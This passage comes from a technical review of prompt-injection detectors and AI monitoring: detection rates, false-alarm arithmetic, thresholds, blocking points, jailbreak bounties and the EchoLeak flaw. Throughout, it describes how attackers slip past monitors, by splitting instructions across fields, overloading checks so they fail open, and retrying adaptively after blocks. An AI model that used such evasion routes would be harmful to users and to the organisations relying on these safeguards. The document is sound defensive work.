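| DataSentinel | 54–100% | 86–100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41–95% | 95–100% |
| Attention Tracker | 23–43% | 79–100% |
| PIShield | 0% | 15–87% |
| Prompt Guard, first version | 0–4% | 2–63% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 0% | 0% |

Of the other two detectors, one flagged every document and the other flagged none. Results on real documents were similar. For a recruiter, Prompt Guard 2 would have caught every doctored CV but also flagged 41% of the undoctored ones. The first Prompt Guard would have flagged no undoctored CVs but missed 42% of the doctored ones.

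These results are very different from those on short texts. Prompt Guard 2 flagged less than 1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs. Protect AI's sample code discards everything after the first 512 tokens, which may explain why its classifier caught nothing here, although the paper doesn't establish the cause.

Liu and colleagues tested how input length affects PromptLocate, which removes an injection after a detector has found one. They kept the paper, the attack and the model the same, and gave the model either the abstract or the full paper. Attacks succeeded in 13% of cases with the abstract and 45% with the full paper.

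To cover a long document, Meta recommends scanning it with Prompt Guard 2 one window at a time. The windows should overlap, or a boundary could split an injection. But false alarms accumulate across windows, as they do across an agent's tool calls. A 10,000-token paper fills about 20 windows of 512 tokens. If each harmless window has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the whole paper is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Keeping that to 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per window.

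When Liu and colleagues varied the window size, smaller windows missed fewer injections but raised more false alarms, and no detector balanced the two well at any size. Scanning every window is still better than leaving most of the document unscanned, but a team has to set the threshold using whole documents rather than single passages.

Length may matter less to LLM judges. When Li and colleagues surrounded harmful requests with up to 16,000 tokens of harmless text, the judges missed at most 5% of the requests they had flagged without it. Li and colleagues caution that part of the experiment didn't work as designed, so this is weak evidence that judges are immune to padding.

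An attacker can also split an instruction across form fields or conversation turns, so that no single field or turn contains all of it. The scanner in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* caught only some of the instructions split across fields. The remedy is to reassemble the pieces before scanning. For a conversation, this requires the session history, which AdvGuard uses.

### Keeping both versions of the text

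Normalising a text discards information that an investigator may need later. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends checking both the raw text and the normalised copy, logging which characters normalisation removed or replaced, and raising an alert when the raw text contained hidden control characters. An investigator needs both versions in the trace, the raw text to see whether it contained such characters and the normalised copy to see what the detector scored.

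The copies can differ even when there is no attack. Persian spelling uses an invisible character between some letters, and many emoji are made of several symbols joined by another invisible character. Alerting on every difference would flag a lot of ordinary mail, so a team could limit these alerts to places where invisible characters have little legitimate use, such as code, database queries or tool-call arguments.

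The same paper recommends testing whether the detector's tokenizer and the protected model's tokenizer treat unusual characters the same way. This test has to be repeated whenever either model changes. Suppose a team replaces the model behind its email assistant with one that reads Burmese well. The detector and its test score haven't changed, but Burmese injections that the old model couldn't follow may now work. A team can prepare by keeping a fixed set of altered, translated and long examples, both harmful and harmless, and running it through the detector and the new model before the switch.

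### Why fixed tests overstate protection

Almost all the detection rates above come from attacks written in advance. In Shire and Kim's test, for example, the attacker gets no feedback from the detector and never revises a prompt. A real attacker can choose whatever works. If a detector catches 99% of attacks altered one way and 60% of those altered another way, a test with equal numbers of both gives a detection rate of about 80%. An attacker who discovers the difference will use only the second kind, and the rate falls to 60%. It can fall further if the attacker finds an alteration that the test left out, or can see which attempts get blocked.

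Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (USENIX Security 2026) that adaptive attackers defeated most of twelve published defences. Scores on fixed tests are therefore upper bounds on detector performance, as Liu noted when comparing the fifteen classifiers. They may still be fair estimates for a mass mailing that reuses old wording, since its sender isn't trying to evade a particular detector.

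## From score to alert: thresholds, base rates and severity

A detector that performs as well in deployment as it did in testing can still give a team more false alarms than it can handle, because attacks are probably a tiny share of real traffic. Test sets hide this problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agent traces. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

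### A million spans a day

Suppose a monitor scans a million spans a day, 100 of which contain an attack, and catches 70% of the attacks. The traffic figures are invented, but they show how the arithmetic works:

| | 1% false-alarm rate | 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks flagged | 70 | 70 |
| Harmless spans flagged | 9,999 | About 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.7% | 6.5% |

For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.007%, or one false alarm in 14,000 harmless spans. The general formula is:

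precision = s × d / (s × d + (1 − s) × f)

Here s is the share of spans that contain an attack, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When attacks are rare, making them ten times rarer lowers precision about as much as raising the false-alarm rate tenfold. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives figures for a related problem. Precision is 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks and a defence wrongly interrupts 1% of the harmless ones, and 47.4% when both rates are 0.1%.

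The 6.5% in the table is optimistic because detection usually falls when a team makes the threshold stricter. On unfamiliar prompts, Akinrele and Gowda's RoBERTa classifier caught 63.0% of harmful requests at a 10% false-alarm rate, 58.3% at 5% and 43.6% at 1%. *PromptShield* (2025) reports that Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of about 3% and 12.8% at 1%. If detection in the invented example fell to 50% at the stricter threshold, precision would be 4.8%, and the monitor would miss 20 more attacks a day.

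Detectors tested in studies show the same drop in precision when attacks are rare. The best classifier that Shire and Kim trained has an F1 of 0.988, but its precision is 89% when one prompt in ten is an attack, 43% at one in 100 and 7% at one in 1,000. Abbasi and colleagues tested a simple detector with an AUROC of 0.879 on whole agent sessions. With 2% of sessions attacked, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every real one, a precision of 7.6%. Changing only the mix of harmless sessions moved precision between 3.9% and 11.7%, because some harmless sessions resemble attacks more than others do. A team therefore can't take its expected precision from a published test, even if it knows its own attack rate.

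Scanning fewer spans can raise precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share. Suppose only 50,000 of the million spans in the example contain text from outside the company, and all 100 attacks are among them. Scanning just those spans at a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 500 false alerts instead of 9,999, and precision would rise to 12%. But the monitor would miss any attack that starts inside the company.

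### How false alarms add up over a task

False alarms accumulate over a task's tool outputs as they do over the windows of a long document. If the detector flags a share f of harmless outputs, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of n outputs is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Outputs in the task | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |

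The formula overestimates the share of tasks flagged when false alarms cluster in the same tasks. Its estimate was close for ProtectAI v2 in Liu's AgentDojo replay, but it predicts that the first Prompt Guard would flag about 74% of tasks. The detector flagged 53.6%, probably because its false alarms were clustered.

False alarms also accumulate in monitors that check an agent's actions. AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall toolkit, uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, and flags the whole trace if any action fails. Abbasi and colleagues found that it ranked AgentDojo traces well, with an AUROC of 0.930. But with an open Llama model as the judge, flagging a trace for a single failed action would give a precision of only 9.6% if 2% of sessions were attacked.

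### Choosing a threshold

A team can start from the number of alerts it has time to read. At three minutes each, the 10,069 alerts in the first column of the million-span example would take about 500 hours a day. A team with ten hours a day can read 200, which allows a false-alarm rate of about 0.02%.

Next, the team should run the detector over a random sample of its own traffic and find the score that only 0.02% of harmless spans exceed. The sample has to be large because 0.02% of 50,000 spans is ten, which is enough for a rough estimate, while 0.02% of 1,000 is less than one. At the example's attack rate, the 50,000 spans would also contain about five attacks, some of them probably with scores near the top. Someone should read the highest-scoring spans and remove any real attacks, which would otherwise push the threshold too high. The team can then check the threshold on later traffic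 that was not used to set it.

*ConformalGuard* (2026) tests conformal calibration, a way of setting thresholds that corrects for limited sample size. In its standard form, a team with 999 harmless scores and a 1% target sets the threshold at the 990th score from the bottom. A new harmless text from the same traffic is equally likely to rank in any of 1,000 positions among those scores, and ten of those positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 1%. On a public collection of emails, conformal calibration kept false alarms within the 1% target. The other methods missed the target by about 1.2 percentage points on average, and one overshot it by 3.0 points. In the million-span example, an overshoot of 3.0 points would add about 30,000 false alerts a day.

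This guarantee holds only while the traffic stays the same. Abbasi and colleagues found that thresholds set in training failed when agents used tools that were not in the detectors' training data, so a team should set its thresholds again whenever an agent gets a new tool.

Retraining the detector is another reason to choose the threshold again. Shire and Kim trained the same DeBERTa classifier five times and each time chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on a validation set, which is labelled data kept out of training. The five thresholds were 0.010, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 and 0.904. F1 on the test set hardly changed, because F1 is nearly the same across a wide range of thresholds. Small differences on the validation set therefore decide which threshold scores highest. A threshold that suits one trained copy of the model may not suit the next.

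Attacks also made up about half of the validation set, so maximising F1 gave false alarms far less weight than they would have in real traffic. Shire and Kim advise adding harmless text about security to the validation set, which at least reveals the problem before launch. They also raise the possibility of separate thresholds for different kinds of input, but have not tested this. They warn that attackers could exploit thresholds that depend on something an attacker controls, such as message format. The name of the tool that returned the text is a safer basis because the application records it.

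### Alerting on any detector or on several

Teams that run several detectors must also decide how to combine them. Suppose two detectors each catch 80% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless texts. If their errors were independent, alerting when either one fires would catch 96% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Alerting only when both fire would catch 64%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. Real detectors often make mistakes on the same texts, so neither arrangement helps as much as these figures suggest.

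Gakh and Bahsi compared complete systems on their 11,000 attempts to extract a system prompt and 1,000 harmless prompts:

| System | When it raises an alert | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | Its only classifier fires | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Rebuff | Any of its four checks fires | 98.1% | 3.4% |
| Vigil | A rule or canary fires, or its classifier and similarity search agree | 83.8% | None observed |
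| Gakh and Bahsi's own mix | A rule, similarity search or canary fires, or a classifier and an LLM judge agree | 98.1% | 1.6% |

Rebuff's result assumes two repairs that Gakh and Bahsi proposed, and they again tuned some thresholds on the test prompts. Vigil raised no false alerts on 1,000 prompts, but that is too few prompts to measure a very low rate. As a rule of thumb, no errors in n trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3/n, here 0.3%. At a million spans a day, that could mean 3,000 false alerts.

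Vigil requires its similarity search to agree with its classifier, which reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. The classifier alone caught 98.6% of attacks, but the rule discards many of those detections. Gakh and Bahsi's combination lets the similarity search raise an alert on its own. They measured a 1% false-alarm rate for Vigil's search, enough for about 10,000 false alerts a day in the million-span example, so their justification that a match is sure to be a real attack is too strong.

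Adding detectors can also make a system worse. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), which concerns AI-generated images, a combination of detectors had a false-alarm rate 9.4 times that of one of the detectors in it. If 1% of images were AI-generated, the combination's precision would be 12.8%, compared with 56.5% for that detector alone.

### What "critical" can mean

Monitoring tools often sort alerts by severity, with "critical" at the top. The label may mean that the detector is confident, that the attack is of a dangerous type, or that it could do a lot of damage. These can point in opposite directions, as four emails to the assistant show. The scores are invented:

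| What the email contains | Detector's score | Type | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An override phrase and a request for a joke | 0.99 | Instruction override | Very little |
| A polite request to send the latest supplier contract | 0.05 | Data theft | Loss of a confidential contract |
| A demand for the system prompt, which contains nothing private | 0.95 | System-prompt extraction | Very little |
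| A security newsletter that quotes an override phrase | 0.97 | None | None |

If "critical" means a score above 0.9, the label covers every email except the contract request, which is the only one that could do real harm. If it means theft or extraction, the label covers both the contract request and the demand for the system prompt. The label has to be based on damage to single out the contract request.

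Some scoring systems mix these meanings. Akinrele and Gowda's rule engine gives points for harmful subjects as well as for signs of injection. A request for help breaking into a computer and hiding the evidence scored 0.9. An override phrase with a request to encode the output scored 8.4 and also set off a separate flag for especially clear evidence. The total is a reasonable measure of how much a text looks like an injection, but a poor guide to which request is more dangerous.

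The word "severity" can mislead in research papers too. Biswas uses it for how confidently a detector passes the attacks it misses. Across three detectors and five kinds of test data, missed attacks scored 0.01 or less on average. A low score therefore doesn't prove that an input is safe, but this kind of severity doesn't measure damage.

The possible damage depends more on the application than on the wording of the attack. The contract request is serious because the assistant can read contracts and send them to anyone. If the mail tool accepted only approved recipients, the same email would be a nuisance. A team can therefore rate the severity for its tools and data in advance and attach the rating to each span, instead of using the detector to estimate it.

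A team can still combine the separate ratings to decide what to read first. If it estimates a 2% chance that the polite email is an attack and a $50,000 cost for losing the contract, the expected loss is $1,000. If it estimates a 99% chance that the joke is an attack and a $10 cost, the expected loss is $9.90.

The chance that an alert is a real attack should be estimated from checked alerts, not read directly from the detector's score. If people have reviewed 200 alerts with scores above 0.95 and found six attacks, the best estimate for the next such alert is 3%. Calibration error, a common check on scores, measures the average gap between scores and outcomes, and it can miss serious faults. For harmful injections hidden in documents, Biswas found that a Prompt Guard 2 model had a calibration error of 0.06 across all texts but 0.91 on the attacks alone. The overall error was low because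 it included many harmless texts that had correctly received low scores.

### Sorting and grouping alerts

An alert about a damaging action that has already happened should come first, regardless of score. If the trace shows that the assistant sent the contract, someone needs to contain the loss, whereas an attempted theft that the assistant ignored can usually wait. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* adds that the acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much disruption each one causes. An unnecessary phone call to confirm a large transfer is a minor inconvenience, but blocking routine calls at the same false-alarm rate may be too disruptive.

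Grouping duplicate alerts shortens the queue. A monitor should combine all the alerts that the stranger's email raises within one trace into a single case. If he sends the email to 500 employees, the team can investigate all 500 copies as one case. The case still has to list every recipient, because one assistant may have obeyed the email even if the other 499 ignored it.

Grouping alerts by task does little to reduce false alarms that occur at random. If the million spans belong to 50,000 tasks of 20 spans each, 9,999 independent false alarms would affect about 9,100 different tasks. But many false alarms repeat, such as the one PIGuard raises on a routine password confirmation. Once someone has confirmed that the text is harmless, the team can suppress alerts for that exact text from that tool. Suppressing all alerts from one sender or on one subject would be riskier, because it could also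 hide a later attack.

Duplicates also distort the monitor's statistics. If 80 of the day's 100 attacks are copies of one email, a detector that recognises that email will catch at least 80% of attacks, even if it misses every other kind. Counting distinct attacks as well as alerts shows whether a high detection rate comes from one repeated attack.

### Estimating the missed attacks

A team can measure a monitor's precision by reviewing its alerts, but to estimate how many attacks it missed, someone has to label a random sample of the traces it did not flag. They need to read each whole trace, since a single span may not show whether the user asked for an action. Reviewing only traces that scored just below the threshold isn't enough, because most of the attacks that Biswas's detectors missed scored close to zero.

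Checking a small random sample of unflagged spans is likely to reveal missed attacks only if there are many of them. In the million-span example, the monitor misses 30 attacks a day among about 990,000 unflagged spans. A reviewer who checks 1,000 of those spans at random has about a 3% chance of finding one. If the reviewer finds none, then by the 3/n rule up to 0.3% of the unflagged spans could still be attacks, or about 3,000 a day.

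Sampling more heavily where attacks are likely makes better use of the reviewer's time. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged spans come from tasks in which the assistant read an outside email and then sent something out of the company, and 20 of the missed attacks are among them. Checking a random tenth of these spans would turn up about two attacks. Each represents ten, so the team would estimate 20 missed attacks, though two finds are compatible with anything from about 2 to 70. The team also needs a random sample of the remaining spans, or it would learn nothing about injections that only change the assistant's answer.

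A second detector can provide an estimate of the total number of attacks with less work. Suppose one detector catches 70 attacks, another catches 50, and 35 are on both lists. The second detector caught half of the attacks that the first one caught. If the two work independently, it probably caught half of all attacks, which puts the total at 100. If both detectors tend to miss the same attacks, this estimate will be too low. All three detectors that Biswas tested passed injections that change how an assistant answers, and did so with high confidence scores, so comparing their alerts would leave most of those attacks out of the count.

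## Whether blocking on critical detections protects

A team can automatically block activity that triggers a critical alert and leave other alerts for a reviewer. If "critical" means a very high score, this disrupts little harmless work but lets through low-scoring attacks, such as the polite request for a supplier contract. Protection against high-scoring attacks depends largely on where the block occurs and how many times an attacker can try.

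### Where a block can sit

An application can check text at four points, and each check comes too late for something:

| Where the block sits | What it can still prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| User's input | Direct injections, jailbreaks and requests for the system prompt, before the model processes them | The stranger's email, which the assistant fetches later |
| Tool output | The email reaching the model | Attacks that the user types |
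| Tool call | The contract leaving the company, even if the model has obeyed the email | Attacks that only change an answer |
| Answer | A leaked system prompt or harmful instructions reaching the user | Actions that the assistant has already taken |

A check on the user's input is simple to add. In *Prompt injection*, a guide from the monitoring company Coralogix, the application submits each prompt for scoring before it calls the model. If the score reaches the threshold, 0.7 by default, the software raises an error and the application can skip the model call. The guide sets up trace export separately, so the exported trace can record the block but doesn't cause it. A detector's verdict doesn't stop a prompt unless the application acts on it. When Microsoft's Prompt Shields classifier flags a prompt, for example, the application has to block the prompt or take some other defensive action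 (Microsoft, 2025).

Of the checks that can run before any damage occurs, a check on the tool call has the most evidence, because it can compare the recipient with the user's request. But blocking the call leaves the email's injected instruction in the conversation, and the model may propose another call that serves it. Ending the task, or restarting it without the email, is safer than returning an error and letting the model continue.

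Answers need checking even when the user is the victim of the attack. Microsoft warns that an injected instruction can lead the model to produce an answer that makes the user's browser send data to an outside server. The check therefore has to finish before the browser displays the answer.

A "block" triggered by exported spans acts later than all four, because the step is already over. It can end the session, suspend an account or withdraw the assistant's access to a tool. Langfuse's *LLM Security & Guardrails* uses separate libraries to block text while the application runs, and Langfuse to evaluate afterwards how well they worked. Suspending an account makes sense for a jailbreak, since the account belongs to the attacker. In the email example, it belongs to the employee whose contract the stranger stole, so the team would do better to withdraw the assistant's access to the mailbox and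 quarantine the email.

### Delay, streamed answers and failed checks

An inline check adds its running time to the response unless it runs in parallel with other work. For example, the application can check the user's prompt while the model generates an answer, and hold back the answer until the check finishes. This works only if the application also holds back tool calls, and it wastes a model call whenever the check flags a prompt.

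Chat applications usually stream an answer, showing each word as the model produces it. Checking the full answer before showing it would prevent streaming, and checking it afterwards would be too late to block harmful text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that checks the answer as it streams. At every token, it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the application stops the stream if the score passes a threshold. The user keeps any text already shown.

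The block itself can also fail. In one test, the classifier flagged the model's answers to an attacker, but a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly 100 words, after the flag, so the attacker seemed to have defeated the whole system. Teams should therefore test what reaches the user as well as what the classifier scores.

The application also needs a rule for when a check crashes or takes too long. Failing closed blocks the step, which can halt the assistant during an outage. Failing open lets the step go ahead unchecked, so an attacker can get past the check by overloading it. A team can choose between the two for each tool. The email assistant could keep searching the inbox during an outage but hold outgoing messages until the check is running again. The trace should mark every step that ran without a verdict so the team can scan them later.

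### Fifty attempts

Suppose a block stops each attempt with probability d, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is:

1 − dᵏ

| Share of attempts stopped | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

An injection that gets past the block succeeds only if the model follows it. If the model follows a quarter of the injections that reach it, each attempt against a block that stops 95% of injections succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.25, or 1.25%. The chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is then 47%.

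Account limits help because failed attempts leave evidence. When 95% of attempts are blocked, an attacker triggers 19 blocks on average before the first attempt gets through (0.95 / 0.05). If the application suspends an account after three blocks, the chance that any attempt from that account succeeds falls to 14% (1 − 0.95³). An attacker would need 17 accounts to make 50 failed attempts, so the limit works best where accounts cost money or require proof of identity.

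The same limit can shut out ordinary users. At a 1% false-alarm rate, someone who sends 100 harmless messages has about an 8% chance of triggering three blocks, if false alarms are independent. A limit on user accounts does nothing against the stranger, because he doesn't have an account. The team would have to count flagged emails by sender, and he could easily switch to a new email address.

The independence assumption is often wrong for attacks too. A fixed classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so 50 copies of one email amount to a single attempt to get past it. Or suppose a block always stops nine attackers out of ten and stops the tenth half the time. It still stops 95% of attempts on average, but after 50 attempts each, only one attacker in ten has got through. In both cases, the 92% calculated by assuming independence is far too high. Learning from each refusal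 has the opposite effect, because it makes an attacker's later attempts more likely to succeed.

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured the effect of further attempts. In each of 21 scenarios, an attacking model writes a piece of text that a defending model must process, such as an author's reply to reviewers. It has up to 15 rounds and can see how the defending model responded to earlier attempts. The defending model starts afresh each round. The table shows the share of contests the attacker won, out of 315 for each defending model:

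| Defending model | Won in the first round | Won within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

With only one attempt per contest, all three models would have looked nearly immune. The success rate was still rising at round 15. An abstract by Jain and colleagues on the conference website gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%.

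Repetition alone could explain much of the rise. If each of 15 independent attempts had a 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed 14% of the time, not far below the result for Gemini. But a separate experiment on three scenarios shows that learning also matters. All attackers had 15 attempts per contest. Those that could see their earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 contests, while those without that history won none of 36.

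In another experiment, history also helped the defending models. Attackers won 57% of contests when the defending model started afresh each round and 31% when it remembered earlier rounds. This supports keeping a record of an account's failed attempts, but the experiment tested the models' own resistance, without a separate detector to block attacks. The defending models also had no tools to misuse, and newer models have since replaced all three models.

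### Ordinary users count too

A block that refuses everything stops every attack. To compare less extreme options, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, combine the benefit and the harm in one score:

V = (1 − λ) × security + λ × usability

Security can be measured as the share of attackers who never succeed, and usability as the share of ordinary users' sessions without a block. A weighted average combines the two, with weight λ (between 0 and 1) on usability and 1 − λ on security. Suppose a lenient block stops 90% of attackers and leaves 99% of ordinary sessions unblocked, while a strict one stops 98% and leaves 90% unblocked. With λ at 0.2, the strict block scores 0.964 and the lenient one 0.918. With λ at 0.8, the lenient block scores higher, at 0.972 against 0.916.

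The score averages attackers and users separately, so it doesn't reflect how many there are of each. If one session in 10,000 is an attack, then over a million sessions the strict block in this example stops eight more attackers and disrupts about 90,000 more ordinary sessions. The team has to choose a λ that accounts for how rare attacks are and how much damage one could do.

In October and November 2024, Pfister and colleagues collected 279,675 prompts through a public game in which players tried to extract a password from a chatbot's system prompt. The chatbots used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. The defences were a search for revealing words, an LLM judge and a detailed system prompt. When the researchers tested the last prompt of each session against all three defences, each of the three stopped the same attack in only 14.5% of cases. The defences therefore caught different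 attacks, and combining them stopped more than any one alone. Depending on the chatbot's task, between 2.9% and 6.4% of the players who reached a level with all three defences still got the password.

Pfister and colleagues then calculated that ending a session after three flags would have stopped 75% of the attacks that got past all three defences, since players often triggered flags before finding a method that worked. The calculation uses recorded sessions, so it doesn't account for players who would have changed tactics or started a new session. The effect on ordinary users is also uncertain, because they had to assemble the longer sessions for those users from unrelated single prompts.

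The detailed system prompt made the chatbots' answers shorter even when they didn't refuse, a harm that a team counting only refusals would overlook.

### The best case for blocking

The most encouraging results come from Anthropic's work on its own Claude models. Sharma and colleagues built classifiers to stop jailbreaks that extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They began with a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they call a constitution, and used a language model to generate training examples from it. They then trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers.

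Outsiders could earn up to $15,000 for defeating a first version. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, no reported method got answers to all ten test questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable. An improved version, which those human attacks did not test, was trained to block chemical-weapons information and cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and increased computation by 23.7%.

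Anthropic also reports that a bug bounty programme turned up one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in the forbidden area.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that the earlier design could miss requests scattered in pieces through harmless text, and answers worded to seem harmless without the question. To address both weaknesses, they used a single classifier that assesses the answer together with the conversation.

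This classifier cost more to run, so a cheaper one screened exchanges first and passed on only the suspicious ones. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes as it writes. The probe averages its scores over recent tokens so that a single odd word won't cut off an answer. It sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage.

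| Design | Serious holes found | Attempts | Traffic refused | Computing cost compared with first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

A serious hole here is a method that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. The later designs have lower rates than the first, but so few holes were found that the order of the last three could easily be due to chance. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design that has no probe, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

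The savings are clearer. Anthropic says the final system uses about 1% as much computing as running a Claude model. It describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, but that is relative to the original 0.38%, and the drop from the first row of the table is about a third. The rate is still very low. At a million exchanges a day, the system would refuse about 500, including any real attacks.

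These results don't carry over directly to a general injection monitor. Anthropic can define forbidden subjects in advance, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, which are forbidden whoever asks for them. But whether an email asking for a contract is an attack depends on who sent it and what the user wants.

The attackers also need different numbers of successes. Someone building a weapon needs reliable help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model that assumes a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. Over ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer every time is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The stranger needs only one success, so his chance is 1 − dᵏ, which rises with every attempt.

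Unlike Anthropic, a team that receives traces from a hosted model can't access the model's internals or control the answer stream. A wrong block is also more disruptive for an agent, because it can end a whole task.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can use a company's emails and documents. According to the official vulnerability record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the flaw let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network. The victim did not have to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak*, a case study named after the flaw, that the attack needed only one email, which evaded the injection classifier Microsoft had deployed.

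Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, or critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or high. Microsoft's score assumes that the effects reach beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could alter some data, and the database's score assumes neither. An entry by the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 14 June 2025 lists no exploitation. The incident is therefore evidence that data was exposed to theft, but not that anyone stole it.

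Microsoft's critical rating describes the possible damage, so a block that triggers only on high detector scores could still have missed the email.

### Limits that don't depend on recognising an attack

A month after the disclosure, Microsoft wrote that it tries to design its systems so that a successful injection does no damage, rather than relying on blocking every injection. It distinguishes probabilistic defences such as classifiers, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail.

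**Narrow permissions.** If the mail tool can't send attachments to addresses outside an approved list, the stranger can't get the contract that way, however he words his email. For that route, d is 1, so 1 − dᵏ stays at zero after any number of attempts. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* recommends giving an agent only the access its task needs and removing that access after each use. For example, an assistant that only summarises the morning's emails doesn't need permission to send any.

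Such a rule protects only against the attacks it covers. An attacker may control an approved recipient's account, or the email may ask the assistant to delete a meeting. Microsoft also uses fixed rules to block known ways for data to leave. After an outside researcher reported one, Microsoft blocked it and looked for variants.

**Human confirmation.** In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. This can stop a theft that no detector recognised if the user notices the recipient and the attachment. The confirmation window should take both from the tool call, because a summary written by a hijacked model could be misleading. A user who is asked for approval 100 times a day will probably approve the malicious email too, so it makes sense to limit confirmation to actions that are risky or hard to undo.

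CaMeL, a 2025 design, separates untrusted data from planning by using two language models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the first model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as restricted Python code. The second extracts values, such as a date or an address, from untrusted text but can't give instructions to the first. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adds that the second model has no access to tools.

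Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a contract to the address in a supplier's latest email. In CaMeL, one model plans the steps without reading the email, and a second extracts the address. An injection can't add a step to the plan, but it could make the second model return a stranger's address. CaMeL labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and ordinary software checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. If the stranger isn't among the contract's permitted readers, the software blocks the call.

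*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL with sandboxing, which restricts what a program can reach. A sandbox that permits email can't stop an injected instruction from sending private data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can check where the data came from. But the paper adds that CaMeL's use of Python makes it hard to prove in advance how information will flow.

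Such a design has trouble with two of the running examples. If the user asks the assistant to deal with anything urgent, the plan depends on what the emails say, so a model that can't read them has little to plan with. A recruiter's assistant has to base its score on the CV, and a hidden line there could make the second model return a high score. The labels would correctly trace that score to the CV but wouldn't show that it was wrong.

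These limits also require a team to write the policies, keep lists of approved recipients up to date and handle legitimate exceptions, such as a new supplier who needs a contract today. A classifier is much quicker to install, so it is a reasonable first step while the team narrows the permissions. It is also a useful extra check for attacks that the policies don't cover.

### After an alert

An alert can still reduce the damage when a block comes too late. The trace may show which email the assistant was reading, what it sent and to whom. Microsoft's security portal can display Prompt Shields alerts alongside other incidents, so a team can check, for example, whether the same sender also tried to steal passwords.

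The next step is containment. The team can withdraw the assistant's access to the mailbox and remove copies of the email from other inboxes before other assistants read them. It should also check whether the assistant saved anything from the email in its long-term memory, since a new session could retrieve it. If the assistant disclosed a password, the team can change it. The company can't recall a contract, but it can at least warn the supplier.

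Alerts about blocked attempts are useful too, since the average attacker in the earlier example triggers 19 blocks before getting through. A team that responds to the first few may have time to suspend the account or tighten a permission, but if an attacker gets through on the first try, there is no earlier block to alert the team.

Repair means correcting whatever let the attack work, which may be a permission, a missing check or a detector's threshold. Langfuse suggests looking for faults in the blocking tool by comparing its scores with human labels on some of the traces.

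A team should also repeat the attack more than once in a test environment after the repair. When Jain and colleagues replayed sequences of inputs that had already succeeded, the sequences worked again on the same model in only 67% of trials. A single failed replay is therefore weak evidence that a repair worked, because about a third of replays would fail without one. If the trials were independent, three replays in a row would fail without a repair only about 4% of the time.
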